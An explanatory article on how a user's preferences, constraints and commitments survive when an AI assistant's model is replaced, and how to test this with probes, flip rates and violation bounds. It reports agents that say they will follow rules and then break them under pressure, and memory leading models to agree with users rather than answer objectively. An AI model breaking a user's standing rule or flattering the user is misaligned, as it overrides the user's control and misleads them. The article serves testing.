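# Do a user's preferences and constraints survive when an AI assistant is replaced?

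## What an assistant keeps about its user, and how assistants get replaced

An AI assistant is a product built around a large language model, a program that its developer has trained to produce text, answer questions and carry out tasks. Many assistants are also agents, which means they use other software to do things like search files, book appointments and send email. With use, an assistant accumulates information about its user, and companies now store much of this information between conversations. The stored information outlasts the models themselves. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that ChatGPT regularly gets new models and retires old ones, and that users' earlier conversations and stated preferences can carry over, while tone or style may change. The model or assistant that takes over is called the successor, and it has to work with whatever its predecessor left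 behind.

### Preferences, constraints and commitments

Ruth, an invented user, has worked with one assistant for a year. She wants short answers, has a nut allergy, and forbids the assistant to send email without her approval. The assistant has promised her a draft of a grant report by Friday.

Ruth's wish for short answers is a preference, meaning a wish about how things are done that the assistant can depart from, though the result will be worse. Her email rule is a constraint, meaning a rule about what the assistant must or must not do that holds until she revokes it. Sending even one email without her approval breaks the rule, no matter how many others the assistant held for approval. Her allergy is a fact about her, but it creates a constraint that the assistant must not recommend or order food containing nuts for her. An assistant can save the fact without applying the constraint.

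The Friday draft is a commitment, something the assistant has agreed to do or the user has confirmed, and that is not yet fulfilled. The commitment ends when Ruth receives the draft or cancels it. If a successor keeps working on the draft after that, it is making an error. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry records from one session to the next, calls this error a stale commitment.

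Not all researchers separate preferences from constraints. Ding and colleagues count constraints as preferences, and treat preferences as standing instructions, unlike facts, which an agent only weighs. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents ask questions that will help them later, uses "standing rule" for a long-term preference that settles a recurring decision across future tasks. Ruth's preference for short answers and her email rule would both qualify. Separating the two is more useful for judging a migration, because Ruth can accept an occasional long answer but not an occasional breach of her email rule.

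When Ruth approves an email, she authorises only that email. Ding and colleagues warn that stored preferences can widen with use, so that a liking for fast checkout gradually becomes permission to skip confirming a purchase. A summary of Ruth's history that reads "Ruth approves emails to the funder" would widen her approvals in the same way, even if she had approved every such email so far.

All of this is separate from the safety behaviour that a developer builds in for everyone, such as refusing to help make a weapon. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) contrasts training written principles into the model with enforcing rules outside it, for instance with software that checks inputs and outputs. Companies also keep their safety systems apart from personalization. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, switching memory off does not disable certain limited uses of context for safety. Ruth's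 email rule is her own, though it may look like a safety rule. She can lift it at any time, and another user may want the assistant to clear an inbox unasked. A successor could therefore pass all of its developer's safety tests and still break Ruth's rule.

### Where the information sits and how it reaches an answer

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. An ordinary conversation does not change them. A model's context is the text available to it when it produces an answer, which the surrounding software sends with the request. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the software has to send Ruth's first message again with her second for the model to have both.

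Most of what an assistant has on Ruth must therefore enter the context as text. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as *A* = (*M*, Σ, *P*). *M* is the model. Σ is the external state, which for Ruth means everything specific to her that the product keeps as text or records outside the model. *P* is the interaction protocol, which covers the task description and prompt format. They define a model transition as replacing *M* with *M′* while leaving Σ and *P* unchanged.

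**Instructions.** The simplest part of the external state is text that Ruth writes herself. In ChatGPT, OpenAI calls this text custom instructions and defines it as direct guidance about what the assistant should know and how it should respond. The software adds the text to the context of new conversations, so the assistant doesn't have to search for "keep answers short".

A **memory store** is a set of saved records about a user that the software puts into the context of later conversations. Ruth can ask for a record, or the assistant may make one unprompted. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, distinguish the writer, the model that turns experience into saved memory, from the reader, the model that later uses it. The record's format affects what is saved. A writer producing free notes may record that Ruth expects a draft on Friday, merge this with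 another note, or leave it out. A fixed schema, a form with set fields, would require an entry such as "grant report, deadline, Friday", but it can hold only the kinds of fact its designers foresaw.

Product settings also determine what an assistant remembers. Anthropic's assistant Claude saves memory as separate topics that users can read and edit, but by default it stores no health topics, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives an example close to Ruth's case, a gluten allergy that Claude will take into account when suggesting recipes if the user changes this setting. Claude does not go back and save what the user said before the change. ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive details that a user shares. The same sentence about nuts may therefore be stored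 by one assistant and not the other, even before either is replaced.

**Conversation history.** The full record of past chats holds the most detail, including the exact words in which the assistant promised the draft. A year of chats is usually too much to send with every request, so the software searches them and sends only the passages that seem relevant. These searches commonly rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model, the embedder, computes from pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software splits the history into chunks and stores an embedding with each. When Ruth asks something, it computes an embedding of her question and passes the model the text of the chunks with the most similar embeddings. As Goyal and Ray point out, the answering model never inspects the numbers, so a new answering model can use the stored embeddings.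 Replacing the embedder requires recomputing all of them, because the new embedder's numbers mean something different even if its lists have the same length.

An assistant can also use chat history to build a memory that keeps changing. OpenAI says that ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, but that details drawn from past chats may change as the system updates what is useful. OpenAI advises users to put anything they always want remembered into a saved memory. Ruth's email rule belongs there or in her instructions.

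**A personal adapter.** A system can store some of what it learns about Ruth as numbers instead of text, in an adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one user or task and applied on top of an unchanged base model. The usual kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights, *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes (*W* + *BA*)*x* instead of *Wx*. If a layer has 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, *W* holds about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows high, the two thin tables together hold about 65,000. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes one configuration for a phone in which the adapter has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes, while the base model has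 1.7 billion weights.

In their system, the vendor first trains an adapter for a task on public examples, and the phone then trains it further on the user's own choices. The adapter changes the model's computation directly instead of adding text to the context. Ruth cannot read what it holds. It suits habits that show up across many examples, such as the length of answer she likes. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task, so an adapter is poorly suited to storing a single promise about Friday.

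**The shared weights** are the same for every user and contain nothing specific to Ruth, but she may depend on them without noticing. If her old model happened to give short answers, she may never have written down that she wants them. There is then no record of that preference to migrate, and she will discover it when the successor gives longer answers.

### How one assistant takes over from another

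The least disruptive replacement is a new model version from the same company, because the product around the model keeps the user's instructions, saved records and history. The company may still change how it stores memories on its own schedule. In 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's older memory, a running summary of a user's chats, with the current list of topics. It advised users who thought Claude had forgotten something to export the old memory by September 9, paste it back in and tell Claude what was missing.

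An adapter is harder to carry over, because its *BA* was fitted to one particular *W*. If a new base has different layers, the old tables may not fit. Even if they do, the numbers in the base have changed. Apple told developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its on-device model. In June 2026, replying to a question about the next version in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple said it no longer supported adapters as of OS 27. Those adapters belonged to apps, not individual users, but a personal adapter is tied to its base in the same way.

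Switching to another company's assistant changes far more than the model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent's identity, memory, unfinished work, prompts and tools persist, while the model, the machine it runs on and the harness (the software that calls the model and runs its tools) can be replaced. Consumer products do not separate these parts as cleanly. If Ruth switches to a competitor, she loses the old harness, its prompts and its way of searching her history, and her records stay behind unless she exports them or uses an import tool.

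An assistant can also be replaced in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when an automated safety check stops certain requests to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, the product can rerun the request on a less capable model, which then stays in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The new model receives the conversation so far. In longer jobs it may receive only a summary, because many agents use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter text so that work can continue.

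A developer can also make a successor by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as widely used in training this year's leading models.

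The student can learn from text the teacher writes or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) calls these probabilities soft targets and argues that they carry information a single correct answer cannot. If a personalised model tagging a film gives "dark comedy" 60% and "violence" 35%, the tag "dark comedy" alone would hide how close the choice was. For a fixed set of labels ℓ, training can minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*<sub>T</sub>(ℓ) log [*p*<sub>T</sub>(ℓ) / *p*<sub>S</sub>(ℓ)], which is zero when the student's probabilities *p*<sub>S</sub> equal the teacher's *p*<sub>T</sub>.

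This procedure does not affect Ruth's saved records. It can copy something personal to her only if the teacher already holds it, as the old model does when her adapter is attached. That model's outputs reflect her habits, and Chen and colleagues use such outputs to train a new adapter for a new base model.

The table shows the usual outcome for each store. The last column covers the case where a company distils a model to use in its own product.

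| Store | New version, same company | Another company's assistant | Another model mid-task | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keeps | Discards unless the user copies them | Keeps | Keeps |
| Memory store | Keeps; sometimes rewrites in a new format | Discards unless the user exports it; import may rewrite it | Keeps within one product | Keeps |
| Conversation history | Keeps; a new embedder needs a new index | Discards unless the user exports it | Keeps, or rewrites as a summary | Keeps |
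| Personal adapter | Discards unless someone trains a new one | Discards | Discards for the rest of the task | Rewrites if the teacher carries the adapter; otherwise discards |
| Shared weights | Rewrites or discards | Discards | Discards for the rest of the task | Rewrites by imitation |

### Three meanings of "survive"

In this table, "keeps" means only that the information is stored. This is the weakest sense in which Ruth's allergy can survive a replacement, because it means only that the record still exists and she can read it in her settings.

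In a stronger sense, the item survives if it reaches the model when it matters. Suppose Ruth asks the successor for a birthday cake recipe and does not mention nuts. If her allergy is in her instructions, it will be in the context. If it is in an old chat about restaurants, the software has to run a search and find it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. An adapter reaches the model when the software loads it onto a compatible base model.

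In the strongest sense, an item survives if the model acts on it. A model can have the user's nut allergy in its context and still suggest a recipe that calls for ground almonds. Goyal and Ray similarly divide the causes of failure by whether information is lost when a model writes the memory, when the software retrieves it or when the successor reads it. Each needs a different fix, since better search cannot recover a fact that was never saved.

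Good behaviour does not prove that the earlier steps worked, either. A successor may choose a cake without nuts by chance, since many cakes contain none, and a terse successor will please Ruth even if no store still holds her preference for short answers. Asking the successor about its rules settles little, because Kang and colleagues measure what an agent says it will do separately from what it then does under pressure. An assistant may repeat Ruth's email rule correctly when she asks and still send the message when a colleague writes that the matter is urgent.

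## How to test whether a preference or constraint survived

A tester can find out what a replacement changed by giving the old and new models the same tasks and comparing their behavior. Kang and colleagues designed a set of test runs for this, to check whether workplace agents kept obeying rules after a change of model. The same runs work for one user's preferences and constraints, but rules that allow no exceptions need stricter scoring.

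### From a list to probes

While the old assistant still works, the tester first lists what must carry over. Ruth's list has four entries: short answers, the nut allergy, the email rule and Friday's draft. Each entry should give her own wording, its date, where the product stores it, and whether it is a preference, a constraint or a commitment. Some of what she relies on may not be stored anywhere, so Ruth has to read the list herself and add what is missing. She should also remove anything that no longer holds.

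Each entry then needs several probes. A probe is a task with a known right outcome that the tester can give to any model. To test a rule about email, the tester can give the assistant an email tool in a test account, a finished letter to the funder and a reason to hurry, then check whether it sends the letter. This is a better probe than asking "What is my rule about email?", because every model that Kang and colleagues questioned promised to follow the rules, but each later broke some. Kang and colleagues scored each decision twice, once when the agent first faced the situation and again after a message that challenged its choice. Some of their scenarios added time pressure, and others added a manager's insistence or an argument that the rule did not apply.

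For the nut allergy, the tester can ask for a birthday cake without mentioning nuts and then check the ingredients for them. The draft needs at least two tests, one where the successor should continue it and one where Ruth has already cancelled it.

A program can score many preferences and constraints by checking the email log or counting words. Goyal and Ray scored their memory tests by exact match against random codes, which no model could have guessed. A person or another model has to judge tone. Using the same judge for the old and new models helps, but Kang and colleagues caution that one judge may still favour some models over others.

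The test itself may be faulty. Before their main experiment, Goyal and Ray checked that scores collapsed when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the right evidence, and fell further as they corrupted more of it. These checks exposed four bugs. One cut answers off early, and another returned saved answers instead of generating new ones, which would make any model look perfectly consistent with itself.

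### Running both models

The old model runs all the probes twice, in separate sessions with the same external state. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the two runs will differ somewhat. This difference is the reload variation, and the old and new models must differ by more than this before anyone can attribute the difference to the new model. Kang and colleagues measure reload variation as the gap between the two runs' overall scores. Counting the individual probes that changed is also useful, because a loss on one probe and a gain on another cancel out in the overall score.

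Next, the tester runs the probes on the new model with the external state as it will be after any export, import or re-indexing in the migration. Finally, the tester runs them on both models without the external state. For this run, Kang and colleagues removed the agent's persona and memories but kept the task's rules and instructions. In Ruth's case, the tester would clear her instructions, saved records and history, and leave the email tool in place. The effect of the external state is a model's score with it minus the same model's score without it.

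The main measure of loss is the negative flip rate. A negative flip is a probe that the old model passed and the new one fails. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the rate as the share of such failures among the cases the old model got right:

NFR = Pr(new model fails | old model passed)

Older work divides by all cases instead. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) does this for classifiers, and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applies the same measure to language models. Sheng and Lu's version fits a migration better, because it gives the share of working behaviour that the user lost. Published figures are only comparable if they use the same denominator.

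Neither version counts cases where both models are wrong in different ways. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that these cases matter too, because people learn to work around a model's usual mistakes. If Ruth always adds "under 100 words" to one kind of request because the old assistant's answers to it were too long, she won't be prepared for a successor whose answers are too short.

### An example with 50 probes

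Suppose the tester writes 50 probes for Ruth. The old model passes 40 and the new one passes 42. The new model fails 6 of the 40 that the old model passed, but passes 8 of the 10 that the old model failed. When the old model runs again, it fails 2 of the 40 it passed the first time. Without the external state, the old model passes 15 and the new one passes 20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
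| Old model's score | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| New model's score | 42 / 50 | 84% |
| Negative flip rate | 6 / 40 | 15% |
| Losses when the old model reruns | 2 / 40 | 5% |
| Effect of external state, old model | (40 − 15) / 50 | 50 points |
| Effect of external state, new model | (42 − 20) / 50 | 44 points |

A company that looked only at the scores would report an improvement, but six things that used to work for Ruth no longer do. Whether the change is good overall depends on which six. Dividing those six by all 50 probes would have given a negative flip rate of 12%.

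The rerun suggests that about two of the six losses would have happened anyway, but six against two is weak evidence. If eight different probes failed and each was equally likely to fail in either run, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Running each probe more than once would give stronger evidence. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of a small Llama model, ten times each, and compared the results with a single run per version. The single runs missed 42% of the questions on which the versions reliably differed, and 25% of the changes they flagged were noise. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question give a reliability of 0.90, where 1 would mean no measurement noise. Running Ruth's 50 probes three times on each model, with and without the external state, would produce 600 answers.

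In the runs without external state, the new model passes 20 probes with no information about Ruth, so it would still pass them if her records vanished. A pass is evidence that the model used her records only if it fails the same probe without the external state. When the new model fails a probe that the old one passed, the tester can paste the relevant record into the request. If the model now passes, the record was missing or the software failed to find it. If it still fails, the model had the record and did not act on it.

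Each of these results applies only to the direction of the swap tested. Goyal and Ray found that swapping between the same two models could help in one direction and hurt in the other, so switching back to the old model, or on to a third, needs its own test.

### Why a prohibition needs its own count

A tester can reasonably average scores for how well a successor follows preferences, because better answers elsewhere can make up for an occasional answer that is longer than the user likes. The tester should count violations of each constraint separately and keep them out of the average, because good answers don't make up for an email sent without the user's approval.

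A single violation shows that the successor can break the rule, but a test with no violations only puts a probable upper limit on how often it does. If the successor breaks the rule in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

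If 10 of Ruth's 50 probes concern email and the successor passes all of them, it could still be breaking the rule in up to 26% of cases. (The approximation gives 30%, but it works better above about 30 trials.) Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 trials with no violations. Even a 1% rate is high for this purpose, because an assistant that handled 100 emails for Ruth at that rate would have a 63% chance of sending at least one without her approval.

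The bound also assumes that the test would detect a violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the same 3/*n* rule and tells them to check how thoroughly a trial monitored for harm before they draw conclusions from its absence. A tester who logs only the email tool will miss a message that the assistant sends through a calendar invitation. Running one probe 299 times doesn't help much either, because those trials cover a single situation. The 3/*n* bound applies to Ruth's daily use only if the probes resemble that use.

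Harder probes can provide the same evidence with fewer trials. Kaur compares how often an unsafe model and a safe one would fail the same trial. If the unsafe model sends the letter under pressure 90% of the time and the safe one 10% of the time, one clean result is nine times as likely from the safe model. Kaur calculates that a test of rare failures, where the two models fail once in 1,000 and once in 2,000 prompts, would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. If both models fail a probe equally often, passing it doesn't help distinguish them. A good set of email probes contains some everyday requests, to bound the failure rate, and some that put strong pressure on the model to break the rule.

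If a test is run three times, the tester can average the answers for a preference, but a single bad answer should count as a failure for a constraint. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the stricter rule to harmful uses of memory in *PersistBench* because a single one can have serious consequences.

### A 20-probe check

A full test is expensive, so Goyal and Ray examined how well a small one could predict the remaining results. Each of their synthetic histories came with 160 questions. They used the score on 20 fixed questions to predict the score on the other 140, and compared 576 such predictions with the actual scores.

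The short test tracked the long one fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. Its average error was about 9 percentage points on unseen histories and 10 points on unseen pairs of models. On an unseen memory format, the error rose to 12 points, and predictions were about 3 points too high on average. The short test also pulled extreme scores toward the middle, so a very bad migration would look somewhat better than it was.

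Goyal and Ray recommend using the 20-probe check to rank candidate migrations or stop an obviously bad one, and running the full test before approving any. An error of 10 points would hide the rise from 80% to 84% in Ruth's example. The check is weaker still for constraints, since 20 trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, even if all 20 test the same rule. Goyal and Ray's questions also asked about facts in the history and had exact answers, and nobody has shown that 20 probes predict as well for style or for behaviour under pressure.

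### What ought to survive

So far the old assistant has been the standard, but it may have been wrong about Ruth. A successor that repeats the old assistant's mistakes would have a negative flip rate of zero.

An assistant can get a preference wrong by relying on an outdated one. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users, each with six months of conversation, about 4,300 turns on average. Life events change some of these users' preferences, and the users mention the event without stating the new preference. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct frameworks. The benchmark has 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies. Where a preference has changed, one of the replies fits the old preference.

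The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all got wrong without the history. When the models erred on a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. This pattern is consistent but accounts for only a small part of the errors, because the models also did badly on unchanged preferences.

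Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised accuracy on changed preferences by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Replacing the full history with a keyword search lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, from 52% to 42%. A message about a new job contains no words about how someone likes to discuss philosophy, so the search has nothing to match. Mem0, which writes memories as conversations arrive, left GPT-4.1's accuracy almost unchanged.

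The users are simulated, and the "right" answer is sometimes debatable. A majority of three human annotators agreed with it on 87% of a sample of 60 questions. Li and colleagues based the rate of change on real people. They followed 160 participants for 13 weeks and found that 17.5% of planned life events were followed by large shifts in several related preferences. This is a good reason for Ruth to go through the list before the move and state any changes plainly. Otherwise the test will count negative flips against a successor that has correctly adapted to her new job.

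Even a current preference may not belong in an answer. *PersistBench* contains 500 samples, each a request together with 4 to 16 memories about the user. In 200 of them, the model could wrongly apply memories from one part of the user's life to an unrelated request, such as letting the user's schooling affect a medical answer. In another 200, a stored belief could lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. The last 100 test whether the model uses a memory when it should. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on the first group, 97% on the second and 16.5% on the third. These rates overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that favoured samples on which models failed, and for the first two groups they counted the worst of three answers.

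The differences between models are more useful for judging a migration. Claude Opus 4.5 let memories intrude in 18% of samples and failed to use a relevant one in 2%, compared with 4% and 23% for GPT-5.2. A user who moved from Claude to GPT-5.2 with identical memories would have seen fewer irrelevant mentions of personal matters but more forgotten requests. Filtering the memories involves a similar tradeoff. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely matched the request, intrusion fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Ruth's probes should therefore include some where the right outcome is not to use a record, such as checking that her nut allergy stays out of the grant report.

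Remembering more about a user does not guarantee better answers either. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is built from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, each 6 to 249 turns long. Human annotators checked the memories in them. The benchmark tests models on extracting personal information, updating it, finding the relevant item and using it in a reply. The best models picked out the right memory from among 1,000 irrelevant ones over 94% of the time, compared with 21% for a standard keyword search.

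For the last task, Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini alone with the same model attached to seven memory systems. One of them, EverMemOS, raised the share of replies that correctly used facts about the user from 41% to 72%, and the share that fitted the user's general preferences from 50% to 79%. But compliance with constraints that users had set earlier fell from 79% to 73%. Emotional fit also fell, from 2.79 to 2.68 on a five-point scale, and the model became more likely to treat details from role-play as facts about the real person. Another system, A-Mem, raised compliance with constraints to 85% but lowered the use of personal facts to 29%. The model that judged these replies agreed with human experts 83% of the time, so the smaller differences are uncertain. If they hold, someone who switched to EverMemOS because it remembered more would need to test constraints separately to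 notice that it broke them more often.

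## What changes when only the model version changes

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant installs a newer version of its model and leaves her instructions, saved records and history alone. The assistant may still treat her differently, because its behaviour depends on the model's weights as well as on that saved information. The company may not announce the change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models under unchanged names. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

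### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early measurement of such drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Half the numbers were prime and the June GPT-4 called nearly all 1,000 composite, so its 51% was about what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

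Their tests of simple instructions are closer to Ruth's situation. When they asked for a yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the word. A person would hardly notice, but a program that required the exact text would fail every time. Compliance with a request to avoid "sorry" and "as an AI model" fell from 74% to 19%. In programming, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered dropped from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around the code despite an instruction to give only code. With the marks stripped out, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%, so the model's programming had improved even though it followed that instruction less often.

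Instructions also interfered with one another. Between March and June, GPT-4's compliance with three simple formatting rules changed by no more than 4 points when researchers tested each rule separately. When they combined two of the rules, adding a comma to each word and removing quotation marks, compliance fell by 24%. Ruth's preferences and rules often apply to the same request, so some of her probes should test several at once.

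Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the drift was chance. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between the March and June versions. Two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. These models are now more than three years old, so the figures don't show how much a current update changes.

### Training a new model to agree with the old one

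A developer can try to prevent such losses during training. Echterhoff and colleagues tried this in 2024 for adapters that fit a model to a task. They first trained an adapter for the new base model in the usual way, then trained it further on the same task with both the old adapted model and the new one as teachers.

The choice of teacher changes from token to token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the adapter in training predicts the correct token, training pulls its probabilities towards the new model's. If it predicts a wrong one, training pulls them towards the old model's. For token *i*, the quantity to minimise is

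*m*<sub>i</sub> KL(old ‖ adapter) + (1 − *m*<sub>i</sub>) KL(new ‖ adapter),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The adapter therefore keeps the new model's behaviour where that works and borrows the old model's where it doesn't.

This method reduced negative flips, the cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong, by up to 40%. The largest reduction came on a language-understanding test after an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The method requires the weights of both models and a correct answer for every training example, so Ruth could not apply it to a commercial assistant. Even a developer who used it would protect her preferences only if the training examples included them.

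### How many correct answers an update loses

In August 2026, Sheng and Lu measured what ordinary updates do without any such training. They studied five updates within families of open models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. They treated a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. In each update, both versions answered the same questions from six benchmarks: 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and 448 from GPQA, 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K and 5,000 harder ones from MATH, and 164 tasks from HumanEval and 500 from MBPP that require writing short programs. The models always generated the most probable next token, so the answers are reproducible.

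Each cell gives the negative flip rate as a share of the old model's correct answers. The change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
| GPQA | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
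| GSM8K | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
| MATH | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
| HumanEval | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

Overall accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but on every benchmark, each new version missed some questions that its predecessor had answered correctly. Gemma gained 14 points on MMLU-Pro but missed a quarter of the questions its predecessor had gotten right.

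Luck explains part of this. The old models got only about 30% of the GPQA questions right, and guessing would have scored about 25%. A model that guesses right once will often guess wrong the next time, so the high rates in that row don't show much loss of ability. Losses were much smaller where the old model was dependable. Qwen 2.5 solved at least 90% of the GSM8K problems, and its successor got 2.6% of those wrong. Nobody has tested whether the same holds for personal preferences, but if it does, Ruth should worry less about what her old assistant always did and more about what it managed only some of the time.

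### Predicting which answers will break

Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a new version is about to get a request wrong, using measures that software can compute while the models are running. Some come from one model alone, such as its confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. Others compare the two versions. The software can use the old model to score the new model's answer and see how much less likely that text is under the old model, or it can measure how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ.

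They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They counted a signal as useful only if it improved on the new model's confidence.

On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other signals from the old model rarely helped. Comparing the two versions improved predictions for three of the five updates on MATH and helped most often on the programming tests, though not every time. On HumanEval, confidence scored 0.42 after the Gemma update, which is worse than chance, and comparing the two versions' next-token probabilities raised the score by 0.34. The same comparison lowered the score by 0.14 for Mistral. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

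Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer matters. In a multiple-choice question, confidence measures how sure the model is of the one choice that decides the answer, whereas a program can be fluent throughout and still fail because of one line. Some of the data are thin, since HumanEval produced only 10 to 17 flips per update.

A simpler theory is that flips are the cases the old model was barely getting right. This works fairly well on MMLU-Pro, where the old model's low confidence scores 0.74 to 0.84 as a predictor of flips. On HumanEval it scores 0.44 to 0.64, so many of the programs that broke were ones the old model had written with no sign of low confidence.

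On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the difference between the two models' probabilities for the answer options scored 0.94 to 1.00. Any change of answer on these questions was a loss, so the measure was only detecting change. Across all questions, where a change can also be a correction, it scored 0.67 to 0.77, and the score for the new model's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. These lower scores apply to a company running a live product, because nobody has marked the old model's answers.

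### Sending risky requests back to the old model

Even an imperfect signal could be useful if the company keeps the old model running. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Sending back a random 10% would catch about 10% of the flips.

In the Gemma update on HumanEval, comparing the versions caught 29% of flips, checking confidence caught none, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. For Llama on MBPP, the comparison caught 31% and confidence 15%, but accuracy did not change. For Qwen 2 to 2.5 on GSM8K, the comparison caught 27% and confidence 40%, and using the comparison would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The gains are small because sending a request back to the old model also loses any improvement the new one would have made.

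Sheng and Lu chose the comparison signal for each case after seeing the results, so a company would have to choose and calibrate its own on separate data. It would also need access to the models' internal probabilities, which commercial models usually do not expose. The approach suits preferences better than constraints, because a router that catches 40% of failures lets 60% through. Ruth's email rule needs something stricter, such as software that holds every email until she approves it, whichever model wrote it.

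### When the instructions are long and structured

A user might hope that detailed instructions protect them from such changes. In October 2026, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab tested a similar idea in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, using the same prompts throughout, and compared the grades with human ones. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for the grade directly, with some guidance. The other, EXAM, uses a rubric in which the model rates how well the passage answers each of several fixed questions, and those ratings determine the grade.

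Newer versions were not reliably better at matching human grades. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with the human grades on the 2019 data fell from 56% to 36% with the direct prompt but rose from 39% to 45% with the rubric.

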